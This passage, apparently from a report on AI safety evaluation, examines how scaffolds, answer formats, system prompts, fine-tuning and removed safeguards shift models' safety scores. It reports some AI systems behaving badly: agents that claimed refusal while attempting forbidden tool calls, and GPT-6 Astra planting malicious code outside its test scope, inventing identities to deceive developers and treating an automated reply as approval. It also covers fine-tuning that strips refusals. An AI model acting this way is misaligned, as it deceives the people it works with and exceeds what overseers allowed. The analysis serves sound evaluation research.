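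He used four benchmarks. BBQ contains questions about people from different social groups. In about half of them, the accompanying passage does not contain the answer, and a biased model answers with a stereotype. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The third benchmark is a set of 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench, made up of 125 that a model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should answer. The sycophancy test has 500 opinion questions in which the user's stated views favor one answer, and the model passes if it chooses another.

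The three scaffolds work as follows:

- ReAct runs its loop of reasoning and actions for up to five rounds, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool that searches the question.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer for safety and accuracy, after which the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call of the model (a worker) and has a final call combine the workers' answers.

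The full design would have produced 62,808 answers, of which Gringras kept 60,112. Most of the discarded answers were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came by mistake from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

The table gives each model's share of safe answers in direct use and the change in percentage points under each scaffold. The last column covers only the sycophancy questions.

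| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
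| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

The average effects of the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds were statistically significant but equivalent to zero within the margin of ±2 points. Map-reduce fell far outside that margin, lowering the safety score by 7.3 points, or about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions (1/0.073).

### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but the map-reduce scaffold usually leaves the answer options out of the prompts it sends to workers. Gringras recorded the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs. The options appeared in 75 of the prompts that asked the model to split a question, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that went to workers. Workers therefore usually answered an open question, which was often vaguer than the original. The final call saw the original question with its options, but had to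 choose among them using answers from workers who mostly hadn't seen the options.

To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of these safely in direct use and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, recovering 29 of the 32 lost answers. GPT-5.2 recovered 12 of 30, and Llama 4 none of 15. Losing the options therefore explains much of the drop in safe answers for some models and little for others. Gringras also used the new prompts to tell workers to consider the options, so part of the recovery may come from that instruction.

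Few users ask a product multiple-choice questions, so we can infer little from the 7.3-point figure about a map-reduce product that handles ordinary requests. But the same cause can affect those requests, because a scaffold that splits a task can also drop a user's restriction or a warning in the original request. Testing the model directly wouldn't reveal that.

Map-reduce raised the score on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of the harmless requests in direct use and 37.1% under map-reduce. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the unsafe requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. Because three quarters of the requests are harmless, a scaffold that simply makes a model refuse less often will usually raise the score. If refusals fell by 10 points on both kinds of request, the score would rise by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points, even though the model would comply with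 more unsafe requests.

A scaffold's instructions also affect safety scores. In a follow-up on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras compared scaffolds that made the same four calls but gave the model different review instructions. With minimal instructions, every model's accuracy stayed within 4 points of its accuracy in direct use. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss came from questions that the passage did answer, because the models had become too ready to say the answer couldn't be determined. Equally aggressive instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA. These results suggest that knowing a scaffold makes four calls is not enough to predict a safety score, though Gringras did not apply his registered tests to them.

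### Multiple-choice and open answers

Even without a scaffold, question format changes the score. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

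The same models, with unchanged weights, scored 20 points less sycophantic in the open version than in the multiple-choice version, but the two versions were scored differently. In the multiple-choice version, a program extracted the chosen letter and compared it with a key. In the open version, another model judged the answer using a separate rubric for each benchmark. The difference therefore reflects both what the models wrote and how it was scored, so it doesn't show that models are 20 points less sycophantic in open conversation. Gringras attributes it to measurement rather than to a change in underlying safety.

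The answer format can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.2 passed 57.1% of the multiple-choice sycophancy questions and Opus 4.6 passed 42.1%. With open answers, Opus 4.6 passed 75.0% and GPT-5.2 passed 60.0%.

Scoring methods can produce large differences even when the questions stay the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports an experiment with 12 versions of a judging model's prompt, in which rewording alone moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 20.1 points. In an earlier version of his paper, Gringras detected refusals by keywords. On one comparison, this method showed DeepSeek's refusals weakening by 14.2 points, while a judging model showed a rise of 3.6. Another of his scoring programs read the pronoun "I" as a choice of answer, which produced a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks. He found the fault by reading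 the raw answers, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points.

The wording of the test requests also adds some uncertainty. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 370 harmful requests without changing their meaning, for example by translating them into another language and back. Of 20 comparisons between a rewritten form and the original, 6 showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and in most of those the models were safer on the rewritten requests. The most dangerous type of rewriting varied between models.

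A difference of 5 or even 20 points between the safety scores in two reports may have nothing to do with the deployed system. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one should therefore first check that both tests used the same question format, scoring method and judge.

### Small averages and large individual changes

In Gringras's data, the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in whether an answer is safe. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1%, about 33 times as much. A developer might conclude from this that testing the bare model is enough.

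The sycophancy column of the first table shows why that would be wrong. Under map-reduce, the five models changed by −16.8, −4.2, +3.3, +1.2 and +18.8 points, an average of about +0.5, close to the pooled +0.4. The variation that "scaffold type" explains depends only on such averages, so a fall for one model and a rise for another largely cancel out.

Suppose a company accepts a failure rate of at most 60% on this test. Opus 4.6 fails 51.0% of the questions in direct use, which leaves a margin of 9 points. Based on the average effect of map-reduce, the company expects the failure rate to hardly change, so it deploys. Under map-reduce, however, Opus 4.6 fails 67.8% of the questions, which is above the company's limit.

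The average is just as unhelpful for a model that nobody has tested in the scaffold. The five changes have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If they were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth model would be

0.5 ± 2.78 × 13 × √(1 + 1/5),

or from about −39 to +40 points. (The factor 2.78 comes from the t distribution and is large because there are only five models.) The assumptions are crude, but a better formula would not turn these data into a useful forecast. Even under ReAct, which passed the equivalence test on average, Mistral Large 2 lost 2.8 points and Llama 4 gained 2.4.

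Gringras examined why the models moved in opposite directions. When a model split a sycophancy question, it sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus 4.6 did this in 50% of cases, and passed 19% of those questions compared with 46% of the others. Llama 4 did it in only 26% of cases, and passed 12% of those questions compared with 36% of the others. Perhaps splitting the question hid the user's opinion from Llama 4's workers more often than from Opus's. The analysis was exploratory, and the questions that led a model to copy the opinions may already have been harder.

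Some of Opus's apparent decline also comes from the scoring. Gringras counted an answer as unsafe if his program could not read it. Under that rule, Opus lost 14.7 points with map-reduce across the multiple-choice benchmarks, but it lost 10.7 when he excluded unreadable answers. The 14.7-point figure may be the right one for a product that needs readable answers, but it overstates the change in the model's tendency toward bias or flattery.

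The study has one author, who built the test pipeline mostly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. He used the same code path for every model and published the code. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. An independent team still needs to repeat the work with a pipeline built another way.

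Gringras also measured only proxies for safety: bias, flattery, false beliefs and excessive refusal. He did not test scheming, hacking or help with weapons, the dangers that usually decide whether a model is released. His ReAct agent had three harmless tools and used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs, so the finding that ReAct barely matters should not reassure anyone whose agent can send email or move money.

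### From refusals in chat to actions with tools

A chat refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests in text. An agent can also do harm by calling tools, so the rate is useful for judging an agent only if the model's refusals carry over to tool calls.

AgentHarm, a benchmark from 2024, tests agents on harmful multi-step tasks using simulated tools. Its public test set has 176 prompts built from 44 tasks, according to *When Refusals Fail* (2025). *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that newer models refused between 35.2% and 94.3% of the harmful tasks, depending on the model. But we can't tell from agent results alone how well chat results would have predicted them.

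Measuring how tool access affects safety requires matched requests. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five open-weight models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, first in plain chat and then with tools available. It used fixed rules in code to classify tool calls as unsafe, for instance when a call left out a required approval. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

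| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all requests | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | about 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | about 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | about 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | about 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | about 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat, so the chat result carries some information, though how much depends on the model. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often on the requests it had refused as on the rest, while Qwen made them nearly as often on both. The two models refused 75% and 76% of requests in chat, yet with tools Qwen made unsafe calls almost twice as often as Llama.

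A low rate of unsafe calls may only mean that a model seldom uses tools. Command R called a tool on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. But it used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its rate of unsafe calls could rise sharply in a scaffold that prompts it to use tools more often.

When tools were available, the requests also named the tools to use, so the different wording may explain some of the gap between the two conditions. Several of the models are also small or old, so the rates should not be applied to a frontier model.

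*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested frontier models by scoring both the final message and the tool calls of each run. It counted the runs in which a model refused in words but had attempted a forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had attempted such a call in 211 of the 266 runs that ended in a refusal (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these models may have looked at forbidden data before declining to pass it on, which is less serious than leaking the data but still a breach if the agent had no right to look. Most of the scenarios used jailbreak techniques, so the rates don't show how often this happens with ordinary customers.

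The gap between chat and action may arise partly because a harmful chat request usually states the harm, whereas an agent may encounter it halfway through a harmless-sounding task. *SEAM* (2026) reports tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the testers added one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction, the rate of harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22.0% for every general-purpose model. Chat benchmarks test the easier case, in which the user states the harm outright.

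The same tests include a very good safety score that would be dangerous to carry over. GPT-6.1 Sol, at high reasoning effort, took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of runs it looped until it reached the step limit. A better scaffold might stop the looping, and harmful actions could then become more common without any change to the weights. An agent's safety score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how often the agent completes comparable harmless tasks.

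Scaffolds can also improve refusals. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 that never refused harmful tasks in a scaffold without a refusal mechanism. With an added safety reasoning step and refusal as an available action, both refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed most harmless ones. The original 0% refusal rate reflects the first scaffold more than the models. It would be wrong to use that rate for a product that lets the models refuse, or to claim the 90% rate for a product without the safety reasoning step.

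### Grok's system prompt in May and July 2025

A developer can change the system prompt in minutes without changing the model's weights. xAI has blamed such changes for two public failures of its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

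The second failure came less than two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the behavior to an update to code upstream of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was active for 16 hours, and Wccftech quotes xAI as describing the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

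xAI's engineers then looked for the responsible instructions by ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time and testing again. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced their findings. They blamed three lines, which told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way like a human. By xAI's account, the instruction about tone led Grok to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread when it should have refused.

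None of the three lines mentions a dangerous subject, and a reviewer could easily have taken the last two for matters of style. A safety test of single questions might also have missed the problem, because the behavior depended on what others had already written in the thread.

xAI had a reason to prefer this explanation, because a company can delete a bad line in the prompt much more easily than it can retrain a model. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that he was not surprised by the toxic content, given that developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. The two explanations are compatible. The weights must have been able to produce the posts, and the new instructions made them likely.

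In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), legislators asked whether evaluations before the 14 May and 4 July updates had shown any warning signs. If xAI's account is right, the May change bypassed review, and the harmful July instructions went live three days after the 4 July release, so even a perfect result for that release would not have covered them.

Prompts also interact with tools. In mid-July, xAI described a separate fault in its new model, Grok 4, in a statement that Willison (2025) also quoted. When asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded by changing the prompts. Asking Grok 4 the same question without web access would not have exposed the fault.

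### Measuring the effect of a system prompt

The Grok incidents show that a prompt can do great damage, but they don't show how much a typical change matters. Cartagena and Teixeira measured this by running the same scenarios under three system prompts. The neutral prompt described the model's role and tools. The second added a few sentences urging the model to call tools proactively, and the third added an instruction to check authorization first and explain any refusal. The table shows how often each model attempted no forbidden call.

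| Model | Encouraging tool use | Neutral | Stressing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 80% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 31% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24% | 33% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50% | 21% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 30% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 23% | 60% |

The safety instruction helped every model, but the gain ranged from 15 points for Claude to 42 for GPT-5.2, so its effect on one model is a poor estimate of its effect on another. The models' ranking also changes with the prompt. DeepSeek has the lowest score under the neutral prompt and the second highest under the prompt that encourages tool use.

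DeepSeek's odd result arises because a run without tool calls always counts as safe. When the prompt encouraged tool use, the share of its runs without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%, for reasons Cartagena and Teixeira could not establish. The same scoring rule inflates Claude's lead, since Claude made no call in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, the six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time.

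A stricter prompt can raise a safety score in two ways. The model may get better at recognising unsafe requests, or it may just refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's eyesight from their readiness to say "I see it", keeps the two apart. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. With z(p) as the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area below it, the model's ability to tell the two kinds apart is

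d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and its reluctance to refuse, called the criterion, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this method to 13 models, with eight families of system prompt at three levels of clarity. The prompts mainly shifted the criterion, with smaller and less consistent effects on d′. Clearer safety instructions made models refuse more but did not reliably make them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

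If this holds for a given product, d′ carries over to a new system prompt better than the refusal rate does. Suppose a model refused 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones in an evaluation, so that d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The operator then writes a more permissive prompt that lowers refusals of safe requests from 10% to 2%. If d′ is unchanged, z(H) falls to 2.12 − 2.05 = 0.07, and the model refuses only about 53% of unsafe requests.

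The operator can measure F using only harmless requests, which are easy to collect, and get an early warning before retesting the unsafe ones. The estimate requires the evaluator to have published both H and F, and it assumes that d′ stayed the same, which was only roughly true across the 13 models. It also covers only refusals in words, so the operator of an agent would still have to count its tool calls.

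## Allowing for fine-tuning and removed safeguards

Unlike a new system prompt or scaffold, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Some people can also run a model without the filters that protect the public product. In either case, a test of the safeguarded model is a poor guide to what people can do with it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, removing the refusals and adding practice in biology, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The 0% score correctly described the released model's behavior, but it was useless for estimating what someone could get the model to do by changing its weights.

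### Who can make such changes

Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restrictions on the training data. Other developers screen the data, but researchers have repeatedly found ways past the screening. The developer still keeps the weights, so it can test the private copy or withdraw it.

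Anyone who downloads open weights can train them privately, and the developer can't recall the weights. People who modify a model may take on legal duties of their own, but those duties do little to deter someone who intends to use it to commit a crime.

An insider or a thief could take a closed model's weights and run them without the developer's filters. The theft could be worse than a leak of the public model, because developers often keep "helpful-only" research versions that refuse almost nothing. METR's "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently one of these.

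Developers also vary the safeguards on a single model. Anthropic, for example, offers one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. If the two products use the same weights, evidence that one can find a security flaw also applies to the other, but a jailbreak test of one doesn't show how well the other resists jailbreaks.

### What retraining does to a safety result

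Refusals are easy to train away. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. A company that trains a model on its own customer-service records may therefore unintentionally lower the model's refusal rate.

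Removing a model's refusals need not reduce its abilities. OpenAI brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while maintaining its scores on general benchmarks. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models refused far less after fine-tuning but answered multiple-choice chemistry questions about as accurately as before.

If an attacker can raise a model's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to nearly 100%, the bound B in the inequality m(c) + B < T must cover almost the whole scale, and no realistic safety margin is that large. Anyone assessing open or stolen weights should treat refusal training as absent.

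Fine-tuning can also change behavior well outside the subject of the training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Most companies don't fine-tune on deliberately harmful examples, so this figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for an ordinary fine-tuned product. But a company that retests only the skill it trained would miss such a change.

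Fine-tuning may weaken safeguards even when developers remove dangerous material from the training data instead of relying on refusal training. AISI tested this kind of filtering on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

Compression usually has a smaller effect than fine-tuning or removing safeguards. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that 4-bit versions of some older chat models largely kept the originals' scores on tests of traits such as toxicity, fairness and privacy, while 3-bit versions did significantly worse. A result for the full model is therefore a fair first guess for a 4-bit copy, but a poor one for a 3-bit copy.

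### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can respond by making the dangerous changes itself before release and testing the result. Let A be the set of changes that an attacker could afford to make to weights w, and let a(w) be the weights after change a. Extending the earlier definition of capability, the quantity of interest is

worst(w) = max over a in A and over e of s(a(w), e),

where e is again the elicitation. The developer tries the strongest changes it can think of and uses its highest score as an estimate of this maximum.

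OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They simulated this attacker by training the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, which reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

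For biology, they used public and internal data to train the model to comply with harmful requests and to use a web browser. They also used OpenAI's o3 to insert errors into laboratory protocols for the model to find, because early experiments had shown that finding such errors was its weakest skill compared with experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, with access to a terminal and a browser.

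The biology training helped a good deal, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It beat a helpful-only version of o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, the two models scored similarly on average.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model tested scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of the remaining failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which practice at hacking did not fix.

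OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in either field. This conclusion relied on the finding that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. If o3's rating was too low, the comparison does not correct for that mistake.

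Wallace and colleagues also asked whether the release would give attackers anything new. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. They had not fine-tuned the competing models, so the comparison understated what attackers could do with those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But a small improvement can still be a bad argument for release because, as they warn, a series of open models, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release appearing to matter.

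The study used a near-final checkpoint, which Wallace and colleagues describe as having capabilities similar to the final model's. As with o1, this raises the question of whether the results apply to the final model. The question matters less here because an attacker can retrain the released weights too, and a small initial difference would probably affect the results less than the heavy training that followed.

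### When the upper estimate is too low

A worst-case test finds only the worst case the developer managed to produce. It gives an upper estimate if the developer trained the model at least as well as any attacker will.

OpenAI could make a strong case in August 2025 that its fine-tuning was at least as good as most attackers could manage, since few could match its training software. It also tried several other ways of raising the hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points. Retrying would eventually help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

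The claim was weaker for data and tools. The training set was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolds were basic, although earlier research had found that dividing work between several agents can improve hacking. OpenAI had also reduced some biology data in gpt-oss's original training, which an attacker might add back. A comparison with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, suggested that this would bring no quick gain, but nobody tested it more fully by training gpt-oss on the missing data.

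The estimate also becomes outdated, because open weights stay available while training methods and data improve. Someone who relies on it later needs to allow for progress since it was made, or repeat the fine-tuning with current methods.

Closed models are better protected against this, because the developer can replace them and attackers can't train them freely. The protection is temporary if open models catch up, since attackers may then be able to remove the safeguards from an open model with similar capabilities. In 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

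### Correcting a score for refusals

A developer without a helpful-only version can make an easier correction by counting every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI did this in its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra. The thresholds in the table are levels of expert performance that OpenAI uses as warning signs.

| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
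| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The correction moves Astra across the threshold only on tacit knowledge. That test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasive replies. Another common correction, which SecureBio uses, leaves out the refused questions and would give 38/44, or 86%. This is the better guess if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, but counting them all as correct is safer for an upper estimate.

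Neither correction replaces a test of a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra for its more demanding "Critical" threshold. It did slightly better than the ordinary version at predicting which animal cells a coronavirus can enter (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Helpful-only training changes the model's weights, which slightly raises some scores and lowers others, so it makes sense that OpenAI takes the higher score.

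### Results before and after safeguards

Worst-case tests don't measure how well the safeguards protect the product most people use. Bowen and colleagues therefore argued in March 2025 that developers should publish results from both before and after adding safeguards. Their review found that companies rarely published both. Anthropic mainly reported on versions with few refusals, and Google on the finished Gemini 1.5. OpenAI's system card for o1 was the best example they found of reporting both.

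They illustrated the argument with four models. They estimated the models' knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough that the models hardly ever refused. To test the safeguards, they rewrote such questions as open requests and kept 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
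| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Someone who saw only the first column would think o1 and GPT-4o equally dangerous. Someone who saw only the second would think o1 as safe as Gemini. Multiplying the columns gives a rough chance that a dangerous request gets a correct answer, about 9% for o1, 36% for GPT-4o and 6% for Gemini. Without safeguards, the chances become about 72%, 72% and 45%. Losing its safeguards would make o1 eight times as likely to help, and GPT-4o only twice as likely. (This assumes that models answer the open requests as accurately as the multiple-choice questions, which is generous to the attacker.)

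With 39 requests, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's compliance runs from about 34% to 66%, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as measurements of the models. The verdicts also depend on the limits chosen. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), used 60% accuracy and 20% compliance and called these limits arbitrary. If 80% accuracy were acceptable, none of the four models would count as dangerously capable, though OpenAI would still need to improve GPT-4o's refusals before building a stronger model with the same methods.

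Bowen and colleagues argue that developers need to know both a model's refusal rate and its capabilities without safeguards, even when one result seems to make the other unnecessary. If a model can't do serious harm even without safeguards, developers still need its refusal rate to plan for better models, and they need to know what a model with working safeguards could do if those safeguards failed.

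The objection is reasonable for a decision about one fixed configuration, but much less so for an old result. The refusal rate becomes important if a new model has the capability that the earlier one lacked, and the capability becomes important if someone gets around the filters. A reader who has both results can still draw some conclusions after either change.

Testing a model before safeguards are added can miss capabilities that better elicitation would find. Testing it afterward covers only the jailbreaks that the testers tried, so the result is a lower limit on the harm an attacker could do. Both limitations make the model look safer than it is.

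### GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it on hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation, with the classifiers that block dangerous hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in software that others rely on, although that software was outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

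OpenAI's system card gives different figures for AISI's testing. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% presumably come from different sets of runs or different rules for counting an attack. Neither is a fixed property of Astra, since clearer instructions alone reduced the 12% rate thirtyfold.

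The test shows that the pre-release model could carry out such an attack in simulation and sometimes did so without being asked. That is a good reason for strong protection around the model, but the test does not show how often the public product would do the same. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behavior, and OpenAI also monitors all use of the released Astra with tools for signs of misalignment. AISI's figures don't measure how well the safeguards or the monitoring work.

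If the classifiers stopped 95% of such attacks and nothing else changed, the 29.2% would fall to about 1.5%. But a blocked agent might try another way, and the classifiers might miss attacks disguised as ordinary work more often than other attacks. Measuring the product's rate therefore requires a test with the classifiers on.

The simulation adds doubt in both directions. Other language models produced the results of Astra's tool calls, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence about real use. But OpenAI's card notes that models from other developers had wrongly called real systems simulated before acting outside their scope. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, which it sometimes took as approval,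 whereas a real supervisor might have refused.

AISI's later capability test carries over differently, as a lower limit. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes in 12 independent attempts put the 95% lower limit on the success rate at 78% (the p at which p¹² = 0.05). AISI again tested without safeguards and called the results minimum capabilities. For a thief with the model's weights and a similar budget, 78% is a fair lower limit on the success rate against that network.

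Zero Energy had no human defenders and no cloud services, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The result therefore isn't a lower limit for real networks. "Worst case" describes the removal of safeguards but not the setting, which made the test easier.

OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The stricter safeguards are a fair answer about ordinary customers, but they don't help if someone steals the weights or jailbreaks the model. Testing a pre-release version would matter only if later training had made the model worse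 at hacking.

Testing without safeguards is also riskier, because the evaluator loses the protection they provide. In an earlier exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to match what a capable attacker could do. Agents then took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations. An evaluator who can't contain a model may have to test it with some safeguards on, which makes the result a less reliable upper estimate.

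## Predicting behavior in real use before release

Most safety tests put a model in situations chosen because they are difficult or dangerous. Such tests can show that a model sometimes deceives people or breaks rules, but not how often ordinary users will encounter this. In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating that rate before release. In this method, an unreleased model answers messages that real users sent to an earlier model.

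In the notation used earlier, most evaluations measure only m(c), so the reader has to judge how far m(c′) might differ. Deployment Simulation is meant to estimate m(c′) directly by making the test as much like the product as possible.

### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

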